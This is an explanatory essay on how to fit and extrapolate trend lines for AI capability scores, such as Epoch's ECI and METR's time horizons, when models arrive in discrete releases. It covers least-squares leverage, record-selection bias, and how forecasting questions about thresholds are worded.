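# Fitting Trends to AI Capability When Models Arrive in Discrete Releases

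## Capability scores, model releases and trend lines

AI capability trends are estimates of how fast the best AI systems improve, based on the scores of individual models on standard tests. Forecasters use them to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. They usually plot each leading model's score against its release date, fit a straight line to the points, and extend the line into the future. But developers release models one at a time, so the best available score stays flat for weeks or months and then jumps.

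The longest flat stretch in recent data followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 scored 126.19 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general capability score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from a model's results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests for AI systems. No model beat that score until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 352 days later, on 29 February 2024, and it scored only 0.32 points higher. Epoch AI's fitted line for models of that generation keeps rising through this period by about 0.12 points a week, and is at 125.55 on 6 August 2023. A step model carries the best score forward until a higher-scoring AI model is released, so it would record 126.19 for each of the 352 days and fit its trend to those daily values. The two fits can therefore give different dates for the same future score, even though they use the same releases.

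### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a skilled human needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *time horizon* as the human task length at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. The 50% time horizon, the figure people usually quote, is the length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours.

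The measurement starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a computer can check. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them. For most tasks METR pays experienced professionals to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, to the successes and failures. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time. In symbols, for a task that takes a human time t,

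p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b log t)))

where the fit supplies a and b. Very short tasks have a success probability near 1 and very long ones a probability near 0, and b governs how sharply the curve falls in between. The probability is exactly one half where log t = a/b, and that value of t is the 50% horizon. Reading the same curve at 80% gives a shorter time.

The smooth curve does not show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the older task suite. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

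METR uses a second logarithm when it plots horizons against release dates. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last is 1,440 times the first, so on an ordinary axis the early models would all lie along the bottom of the chart. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 4 to 40 minutes is as tall as the step from 40 to 400, and a quantity that doubles at a steady pace makes a straight line. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential trend fitted much better than a linear or hyperbolic one.

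Equal rises on METR's time-horizon chart need not mean equal progress. METR's logistic fit assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. By this estimate, going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart is therefore good evidence about growth in the human length of tasks that AI can complete, but weaker evidence that AI ability grew evenly.

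The level of the horizons is also less certain than their rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human task times through to the results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down on a logarithmic axis without changing its slope. An error that grew with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR's stronger testers took the harder tasks, which would produce such an error.

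### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI addresses a different problem. A single benchmark is useful for only a short time, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one scale with the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the slope, which controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's fit. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The fit finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the reported scores. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared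 through other models scored on both models' benchmarks. The fit does not use release dates, so the roughly straight rise of the frontier over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

The formula does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so both have to be chosen. The predicted scores stay the same if the same amount is added to every capability and every difficulty, or if the scale is stretched and the slopes shrink to match. Epoch AI's table gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150, with no margin of error on either, evidently because those two models fix the scale. Twenty points is thus the distance from a leading model of June 2024 to a leading model of August 2025. Because the scale has no natural zero, it is meaningless to say that one model has "twice the ECI" of another.

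One number per model is a simplification, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. Claude models did better than their general score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests work with images. Even so, the general score tracks METR's measure fairly closely. In the paper's original units, a straight-line relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon had an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit):

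time horizon = exp(3.69 C_m − 4.58)

By this relation, adding a fixed amount to capability multiplies the time horizon by a fixed factor. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 of the paper's units a year, which corresponds to the time horizon growing 7.6-fold each year. Forecasters can therefore fit a straight line to ECI scores directly, but take the logarithm of time horizons first.

### The frontier and its records

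The *frontier* on a given date is the highest score of any model released by that date. A *record release* is a model that scores higher than every earlier release (Epoch AI's term is "SOTA on release", where SOTA means "state of the art"). A *release gap* is the time between consecutive record releases.

Epoch AI keeps separate lists of records for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for non-reasoning models. The distinction matters for a few months of 2024 and 2025. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro set a non-reasoning record of 132.69 on 24 September 2024, but o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, had come out twelve days earlier and scored 136.64. A single list of models that beat every earlier model has 18 entries from March 2023 to June 2026, ten of which are shown below.

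| Record release | Date | ECI | Days to next record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | 352 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 84 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.06 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 | 56 |
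| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 | none by 1 September 2026 |

Gaps between releases on the full list range from 16 to 352 days, with a median of 49. Most releases did not set a new record. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol (161.06) and Claude Opus 5 (161.59) both came out in July 2026, and neither exceeded the existing high score.

Some models also set records by very small margins. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude 3 Opus (122.14 to 128.87) lies inside its interval for GPT-4 (120.78 to 130.06). A modest change in the benchmark data could reverse their order, in which case GPT-4 would have held the record until GPT-4 Turbo on 9 April 2024, a total of 392 days instead of about a year.

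METR's frontier has another gap because it covers only the models METR has measured. In August 2026 METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a time horizon, and the organization warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable systems.

The ECI frontier stood at 162.48 in the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. It has very probably moved since then, because OpenAI has released stronger models, most recently GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

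The time horizon is harder to state because the task suite has too few tasks that are hard enough for recent models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it included a notice that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. The fit needs tasks that the model fails in order to locate the point where it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 already solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left its time horizon poorly constrained. Lee reports an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours.

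*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. The update includes tasks far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), so the 16-hour limit may not apply to it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, gives the latest frontier time horizon as about a human working week, for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with a doubling every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is rounded and second-hand, so a forecast should not treat it as exact.

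### Fitting a line and extending it

The standard way to put a straight line through such points is *ordinary least squares*. Write t for a release date and y for a score (or the logarithm of a time horizon). The line is y = a + bt. The slope b is the gain per unit of time, and the intercept a is the line's height at whatever date the forecaster calls zero. Each model has a *residual*, its actual score minus the line's value on its release date. Least squares picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Squaring stops misses above and below the line from cancelling out, and it makes one miss of four points cost as much as sixteen misses of one point. The solution, with bars for averages over the models, is

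b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

a = ȳ − b t̄

The first equation gives the most leverage to models released far from the average date. The second forces the line through the point at the average date and average score.

Epoch AI fits one such line to the 13 record-setting reasoning models in its data, counting each once, and gets a slope of 14 points a year. The line's value on 23 April 2026 is 160.13. GPT-5.5 Pro was released that day and scored 161.71, a residual of +1.58.

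The least-squares line for non-reasoning models has a slope of about 6 points a year. GPT-4 sits 3.2 points above the line on its release date, and Claude 3 Opus sits 2.7 points below it on its own release date. Between the two releases, the line climbs by about 6 points while the frontier stays flat at GPT-4's score. The line passes that score in September 2023, before anyone had released a better model. Nine of the ten models used to fit the line came out in 2024 or 2025, so its value for August 2023 depends mostly on later releases, and a forecaster working in that month could not have computed it.

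For time horizons the slope converts into a *doubling time*, the time in which the fitted trend doubles. With logarithms to base 2, one unit of height is one doubling, so b counts doublings per day and the doubling time is 1/b. With natural logarithms it is 0.693/b. Two models are enough to see the arithmetic. In January 2026 METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320. The ratio is 5.33, or 2.4 doublings, and the models came out 273 days apart, so a line through just these two doubles every 113 days. METR's own regression on release date, for models since 2024, gave 88.6 days. The difference is larger than it looks, since a doubling every 113 days multiplies the horizon by about 9 in a year and a doubling every 88.6 days by about 17. (METR corrected its horizons slightly in March 2026, so these numbers serve only as an illustration.)

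To extend a line to a threshold, the forecaster sets y to the threshold score and solves for the date:

t* = (y* − a) / b

Epoch AI's reasoning trend line is at 161.95 on 9 June 2026, the date of the last model in the fit. At its current slope, the line takes 207 days to rise another 8.05 points, so it reaches 170 on 2 January 2027. On a logarithmic scale, the forecaster counts doublings instead. If the trend is at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches 160 hours, roughly a working month, after two doublings, or 7.2 months. Both calculations give the time at which the trend line reaches a given value. Developers release models on their own schedules, so the first model to score 170 may arrive before 2 January 2027 or well after it.

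## What it means to forecast the date of a capability threshold

Epoch AI's trend line reaches 170 on 2 January 2027. Someone who reads that date off the chart may want the answer to any of four different questions:

- *Release score*: what would a model released on a given date score?
- *Best available score*: what is the highest score among all models released by that date?
- *First-crossing date*: when does the first release at or above a threshold appear?
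- *Internal date*: when does a developer first have a model at or above the threshold, released or not?

Suppose that models released in months 0, 6, 12, 18 and 24 score 100, 106, 112, 118 and 124, and that the pattern continues. A straight line through these points rises by one point a month, so it reaches 133 in month 33. But the newest model at that point is the one from month 30, which scores 130, and the next arrives in month 36 and scores 136.

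| Question | Answer in the toy series |
|---|---|
| What would a model released in month 33 score? | 133 |
| What is the best score available in month 33? | 130 |
| When does the first release at or above 133 appear? | Month 36 |
| When does a developer first have such a model internally? | Month 34, if developers finish models two months before release |

The internal date depends on how long developers hold a finished model before releasing it. If they held it for four months instead of two, the internal date would be month 32, a month before the line reaches 133.

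An estimate is biased if its errors lean in one direction on average, so whether a fit is biased depends on what it is used to estimate. In the toy series, the line passes through every release, so it gives release scores without error. It also matches the best available score on release days, but is too high on every other day. The first-crossing date it gives is too early for any threshold between the scores of two consecutive releases.

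Scores scatter around their trend, so a model can also cross a threshold before the trend line does. Epoch AI's line reached GPT-5.5 Pro's score in early June 2026, about six weeks after that model came out. Epoch AI fits its line only to record releases, so the line estimates what a record-setting model would score, which is more than a forecaster should expect from an ordinary release. At the start of July 2026, for example, the line was more than a point above the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which both came out that month without setting a record.

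### Converting between scores and dates

The best available score never falls, because older models still count towards it. Write M(t) for the best score available on date t, and T for the first-crossing date of a threshold X. Then

T ≤ t exactly when M(t) ≥ X

If the best score at the end of the year is at least X, some model must have crossed X by then, and the reverse is also true. The two events therefore have the same probability. For example, a commenter on Manifold's *Best METR time horizons in 2026*, a question on a prediction market that uses play money, posted a rough poll of METR staff. On average they gave a 68% chance that the longest 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. These are forecasts of the best available score, but they are equally the chances that a first crossing of 16 or 32 hours happens by that date. (The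 poll had only 10 to 12 respondents per question, and it assumed that METR would still report a comparable measure.)

A single best guess can't be converted in this way. A buyer who knows that the best score in month 33 will be 130 still doesn't know whether the next model will arrive in month 34 or month 40.

Some forecasters skip the fitted line and apply the trend's growth rate to the current leader's score. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR staff member, gives an example. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. For this shortcut to work, the forecaster must be careful about when the growth starts. In month 29 of the toy series, the leader is the month-24 model with a score of 124, nine points short of 133. Counting nine months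 from its release gives month 33, the same as the line. Counting nine months from today gives month 38, two months after the first crossing.

### How forecasting questions are worded

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts of both a best available score and a first crossing. The institute surveyed AI experts, forecasters with strong track records ("superforecasters") and members of the public between 20 April and 11 May 2026. For the best available score, respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would achieve by the end of the year. The baseline on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

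Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by 31 December requires a doubling about every seven months. Smooth growth at that pace would have brought the horizon to about 1.6 hours by 8 May. On that day, with the survey still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3.1 hours. That one model covered most of the rise the median expert expected over the whole period. Unless METR later revised the figure, the year-end answer could not be below 3.1 hours, and another 10% of growth would reach the expert median. An expert who had the long-run pace exactly right could still have missed the year-end value, depending on which models came out before the deadline.

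The same panel also answered a first-crossing question, forecasting when a model would first succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% probability to this happening in 2030 or earlier. For the median superforecaster the year was 2028, and for the public it was 2037.

The experts' two answers are hard to reconcile. Eight hours is only 1.23 doublings above 3.4 hours. METR finds that 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends, and at the recently reported pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach eight hours in about four and a half months, in May 2027. For it to reach eight hours in 2030 instead, one doubling would have to take roughly two and a half to three years. The two medians may come from different people, and some panelists may have expected progress to slow sharply. Gaps between releases are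 far too short to explain the discrepancy.

The forecasting website Metaculus has a well-known first-crossing question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad rather than narrow abilities. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, in which the system has to pass as human
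- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common-sense reading
- match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics section, working from images of the exam pages
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play

One system has to meet every condition, so the crossing can't come before some model meets the hardest one, and it may come later if different systems lead on different tests. A trend line for any one test therefore gives at best a lower limit on the date. Metaculus dates the crossing from the first public description of the system and its capabilities, in a talk, press release or paper, so a developer could settle the question with a model it never sells. The question was later titled *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, and forecasters' combined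 estimate in late October 2025 was 17 October 2027.

Another Metaculus question, quoted in Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon*, resolves Yes if METR estimates during 2026 that a model has an 80% horizon of at least three hours. One trader noted that a trend starting from o3 or GPT-5 would reach a little under three hours ten months later. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview exceeded three hours by six minutes. The deadline applies to METR's estimate rather than the model's release. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, so a capable enough model released in late December could easily miss the deadline.

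In Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?*, traders disagreed about where to measure the doubling from. The leading model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour, so doubling it would have meant reaching about two hours. One trader objected that this model was well above trend. The question's author agreed and measured from the trend line instead, which put the threshold at 80 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, going from 80 minutes to two hours takes about four months. Another trader objected that if the leader had been far enough above trend, it would already have met the new threshold, and the answer would have been Yes without any further progress. Both versions are clear, but only the original requires a new model to double the best existing score.

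The level of the line matters less for questions about growth rates. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* uses the best-fit doubling time for frontier models as of 31 December 2026, and one copy of the market gives a combined 70% to values below four and a half months. A forecaster can answer that directly from the slope of a fitted line. Manifold has also run a question on whether less than a year would pass between the first model with a 30-minute horizon and the first with a two-hour horizon. The delays between the line reaching each threshold and a model crossing it partly cancel when estimating such an interval. In the toy series, the line reaches 113 in month 13 and 133 in month 33, 20 months apart. The first crossings come in months 18 and 36, 18 months apart. The line is five months early for the first threshold and three months early for the second,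 but its estimate of the interval is only two months too long.

Forecasts about AI that speeds up AI research often predict when a company will have a system internally, rather than when it will release one. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, estimated when the leading company would "internally develop" a superhuman coder, a system that does the coding work of AI research far faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineer. One of their methods extends METR's trend, which comes from public models, so they subtract the lead of internal models over public ones. Their central estimate of that lead is 1.2 months, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. The Automated Coder, a similar milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), also does not require a release. It is defined as an AI that the leading company would rather keep for coding than its human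 software engineers.

Subtracting an internal lead from a trend line can mix up two of the four questions. In the toy series, subtracting a 1.2-month lead from the line's date gives month 31.8, while subtracting it from the actual release date gives month 34.8. If capability inside a company also rises in jumps, the later date is right. If it rises smoothly during training, the line may be a reasonable guide to internal progress, and the earlier date could be closer. This three-month difference hardly matters for Lifland's version of the trend method, which in a May 2025 update had a median of February 2029 and an 80% interval from April 2026 to 2052.

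### Buyers, regulators and unreleased models

A company that plans to buy AI services needs the best available score, counting only models it can buy at a price it will pay. In the toy series, a company that needs a score of 133 and budgets for month 33 will have to wait until month 36. The Forecasting Research Institute includes the buyer's limits in its definition of AGI, which must be commercially available and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. METR's chart has no such restriction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview says that the company offered the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, so most buyers could not buy the model that set the 3-hour-6-minute record of 8 May.

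The date a regulator needs depends on when its rules start to apply. If a duty begins when a company puts a sufficiently capable model on the market, the regulator needs the first-crossing date. It may still prefer to plan around the line's earlier date, since having inspectors ready in month 33 for a model that arrives in month 36 is usually better than having them ready three months late. If the duty covers models that a company uses only internally, even the line's date can be too late. If the developer in the toy series uses the model internally for four months before release, it has the model in month 32, a month before the inspectors are ready.

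People who worry about unreleased models need to know when a model reaches the threshold inside the company, and they usually learn this only afterwards. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available for internal use on 24 February 2026. It published the system card 42 days later, on 7 April, and METR's measurement followed 31 days after that. If the February version was about as capable as the one METR tested, a model with an 80% horizon of three hours was in use at Anthropic 73 days before it appeared on METR's chart. The Forecasting Research Institute's baseline of 1.5 hours on 20 April matched the published measurements, but a model with twice that horizon had probably been in use for eight weeks by then.

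## Straight lines fitted through release points

The best-known line fitted through release points is METR's trend in time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) fitted it to 12 frontier models released between 2019 and early 2025, using ordinary least squares to regress the logarithm of the 50% horizon on release date. The horizon was 2 seconds for GPT-2, the earliest model, and 110 minutes for o3, the latest.

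The slope corresponds to a doubling time of 207 days, or growth of about 3.4-fold a year. The points lie close to the line, with an R² of at least 0.96. A line through GPT-2 and o3 alone gives a doubling time of 193 days, so including the ten models in between changes the estimate by only two weeks.

Kwa and colleagues give a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, equivalent to 2.9-fold to 4.6-fold growth a year. The interval reflects the limited number of tasks and test runs, but not the choice of models or their release dates.

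### Why the slope is more certain than any one horizon

The interval comes from a *bootstrap*, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample by drawing new samples from the original data. METR's tasks come in families, such as a set of crossword puzzles of different sizes, and each model attempted each task about eight times. In each of 10,000 repetitions, METR's code draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families, and attempts at those tasks, in the same way. It recalculates the models' horizons from the redrawn data and refits the line. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times.

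Horizon estimates for single models are much less certain. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The researcher who wrote the note, and who also worked on the original paper, had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

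The slope is steadier partly because the horizons in the fit span a factor of about 3,300, so a twofold error is small by comparison. The models also share much of their error. Tasks that take a human the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to contain easy tasks makes every model look better. Kwa and colleagues measured how much better or worse each model did on a task than the task's length would predict, and found that these differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models. Because the shared part of the error multiplies all horizons by the same factor, it shifts the whole line without changing its slope.

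This only works for errors that affect old and new models alike. GPT-4 failed nearly all the long tasks, so an error in the rated length of an eight-hour task barely changes its horizon, but it can change Claude Opus 4.5's considerably. METR timed humans on few of its longest tasks and estimated the lengths of the rest. Tom Cunningham, a METR researcher, has pointed out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort METR's measure of how much progress sped up in 2025, and METR acknowledges this.

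A forecaster simulating the trend also has to keep shared errors correlated across models. METR's March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions describes intervals for single horizons that come from separate draws for each model (METR, 2026). Treating those intervals as independent errors would ignore how shared errors cancel in the slope, making the slope look less certain than it is.

METR's bootstrap varies the tasks and runs, but all 10,000 repetitions use the same 12 models and release dates. It therefore shows how much the slope might have differed with other tasks, but not how much it might have differed if a company had delayed a launch or METR had measured other models. Kwa and colleagues examined part of this in a separate sensitivity analysis that resampled the models. With 12 models, about 35% of such resamples omit the newest one. Every resample still contains only models that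 companies released, with their actual release dates.

### Equal weight for every release

Least squares gives each release equal weight, however long the model stayed in the lead. In the toy series from the previous section, a model arrives every six months, and the line rises by one point a month and reaches 160 in month 60. Suppose the month-30 model scores 136 instead of the expected 130. Refitted to all six models, the line reaches 160 in month 53.5. A few days later, a rival releases a model that scores a tiny fraction of a point higher. The best available score has hardly changed, but the fit now includes two high points near month 30, and the line reaches 160 in month 51.8.

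If no model then sets a record for a year, refitting the line gives the same result as in month 30. By month 41 the line is at about 147, 11 points above the best available model. The quiet period affects the fit only once a new model sets a record, through that model's later release date.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. In METR's January 2026 table, Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes on the original task suite, compared with 109 for Grok 4 and 138 for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.1 therefore led by five minutes for two days, but a records-only fit would give it the same weight as a model that led for a year.

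Where a point lies in time also matters. If one model's score changes by δ, the slope changes by

Δb = δ (t − t̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is that model's release date and the sum runs over all the models. A model released at the average date has no effect on the slope, and models at either end have the most. Statisticians call this pull *leverage*. Take the seven reasoning models in the earlier table of ECI records, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. A line through them rises by 14.4 points a year. Adding 3 points to Claude Fable 5's score steepens it to 15.4, while adding 3 points to GPT-5's, near the middle of the period, leaves the slope where it was.

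A new record always arrives at the end of the series, so fitted trends can change quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced AI models find and exploit security weaknesses, and fits an exponential curve to the 80% time horizons of the most capable models at each time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and in May AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

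The difference affects forecasts. AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at 16 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there takes 4.9 doublings, which is 39 months at the November pace and 23 months at the February pace.

AISI also left out each model in turn to see whether the February estimate depended on any one of them. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The fall from 8 months to 4.7 was much larger than this range, so a single model probably doesn't explain it. But the test covers only models already in the fit, so it is little help in predicting the effect of the next one, which will have high leverage and may be far from the line.

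A single strong release doesn't always change the fitted trend much, though. AISI ran a similar calculation on METR's software data from o1-preview onward and got a doubling time of 4.2 months without Claude Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it.

The newest point is often the hardest to measure as well. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon on METR's chart, at 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR dropped the tasks whose descriptions are public, the estimate fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. When METR instead changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this is strictly better performance. The estimate fell because removing the failures on easy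 tasks made the fitted curve drop more steeply.

The effect of such an error depends on the number of other models and the period they cover. With ten evenly spaced models over two years and a doubling time of 90 days, cutting the newest model's horizon by 40% lengthens the doubling time to 94 days. With five models over one year, the same cut lengthens it to 105 days. Adding older models makes the slope steadier but requires assuming that progress had the same pace throughout.

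### Which models to include

In an early online discussion of trends in AI model size, a reader asked for a chart with only the record-setting models. The reader reasoned that a line through records predicts how large the biggest models will be in a given year, while a line through all models predicts the average size. The same is true of capability scores. A forecaster who wants to predict the best available score should not fit a line to every release, because weaker models lower the line.

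Suppose that on the day of each record in the toy series, another company releases a model that scores 6 points lower. A line through all the models has the same slope as a line through the records but sits 3 points lower, so it reaches any threshold three months later. If the gap narrowed over time, the line through all the models would also be steeper than the line through the records.

In METR's data, fitting only frontier models or all models makes little difference to the slope. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% time horizon of frontier models doubled every 204 days. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) fitted a line to all 32 models in a later version of the data and got a doubling time of 6.8 months, or about 207 days, though the points are more scattered (R² = 0.88). The comparison is imperfect because the second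 dataset runs to November 2025 and includes only the models METR chose to measure, not every model that companies released.

The intervals around the two estimates also cover different sources of uncertainty, and each leaves out much of what the other includes. O'Neill and colleagues calculate theirs, 6.0 to 7.8 months, from the scatter of the models around the line. METR's bootstrap interval for the 50% horizon, about 5.5 to 7.9 months, comes from the choice of tasks.

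For a projection to 2030, O'Neill and colleagues used only OpenAI's GPT models, the ten in METR's data with "gpt" in their names. The fitted line again doubled roughly every seven months. Using one developer's models removes some differences in how companies name, time and test their models. But the name filter selected OpenAI's models inconsistently. It dropped o1 and o3, two of the company's strongest models of the period, and kept gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Half of the ten have "GPT-4" in their names. One company's line also can't show when another company takes the lead, as Anthropic did on the ECI with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

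Another option is to keep only each company's flagship releases, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, and drop small updates and cheaper versions. This prevents a burst of minor releases from dominating the fit. But it relies on names, which companies choose partly for marketing, and a model without a flagship name can still be a large advance. On the ECI, o1-mini, which OpenAI sold as the small version, beat the previous record by more than Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4.

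METR's fit comes close to using only models that set a record. When METR introduced its larger task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, and 11 of the 14 had been state of the art. It left out some models because they were far from the frontier at release and so unlikely to change the trend, which is sensible when fitting a frontier trend.

### Lucky records and missing models

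The person who answered the reader's request for a records-only chart warned that such a fit is sensitive to noise. One unusually high early score can change the result greatly, because later models that don't beat it are left out of the fit.

Noise also inflates record scores. A model's measured score is its true capability plus some error, and a model is more likely to set a record when its error is positive. Suppose five equally capable models have independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a doubling. On average, the highest of the five measured horizons will be 0.29 doublings too long, or about 22%. If horizons double every 90 days, this error makes the top-scoring model look 26 days more advanced than it is.

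The bias makes the line too high, and its size probably varies over time, which also distorts the slope. The first model in a series is a record by default, whether or not its score was lucky, while later models have to beat an existing score. The number of competing models has also grown, and measurements near the top of METR's task suite have become less certain. These all tend to make the line too steep. The bias is small when new models beat old ones by much more than the measurement error, and it matters most when the leaders are close together.

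Extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this also affects task lengths. METR thinks it has probably overestimated how long a human would need for most of its longest tasks, which would inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. One rough correction lowers those horizons by about 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

The best way to check whether luck inflated a model's record is to test the model again on new tasks. METR's larger suite provided only a partial check, because 155 of its 228 tasks came from the old suite, some of them revised, so much of any earlier luck would have carried over. If luck were the only factor, we would expect record holders' horizons to fall on average. METR revised GPT-5's horizon up by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's up by 11%, but revised two versions of GPT-4 down by 35% and 57%.

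Errors in comparisons between models are somewhat smaller than errors in individual models' horizons, but METR still sees little sense in caring whether a model is just below the frontier, 10% above the previous best or 20% above it. A records-only rule, however, gives no weight to the model just below the frontier and full weight to the one 10% above the previous best. A forecaster can test how much this matters by adding near-records to the fit, or by requiring records to exceed the previous best by a minimum margin, and checking whether the slope changes.

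Unmeasured models cause the opposite problem. If a record-setting model is missing from the data, the frontier looks lower than it was, and a later model may get the credit for crossing a threshold. GPT-5.5 is a likely example. METR's page gave no time horizon for it, but AISI found it well above the institute's previous cyber trends, and GPT-5.5 Pro set a record on the ECI.

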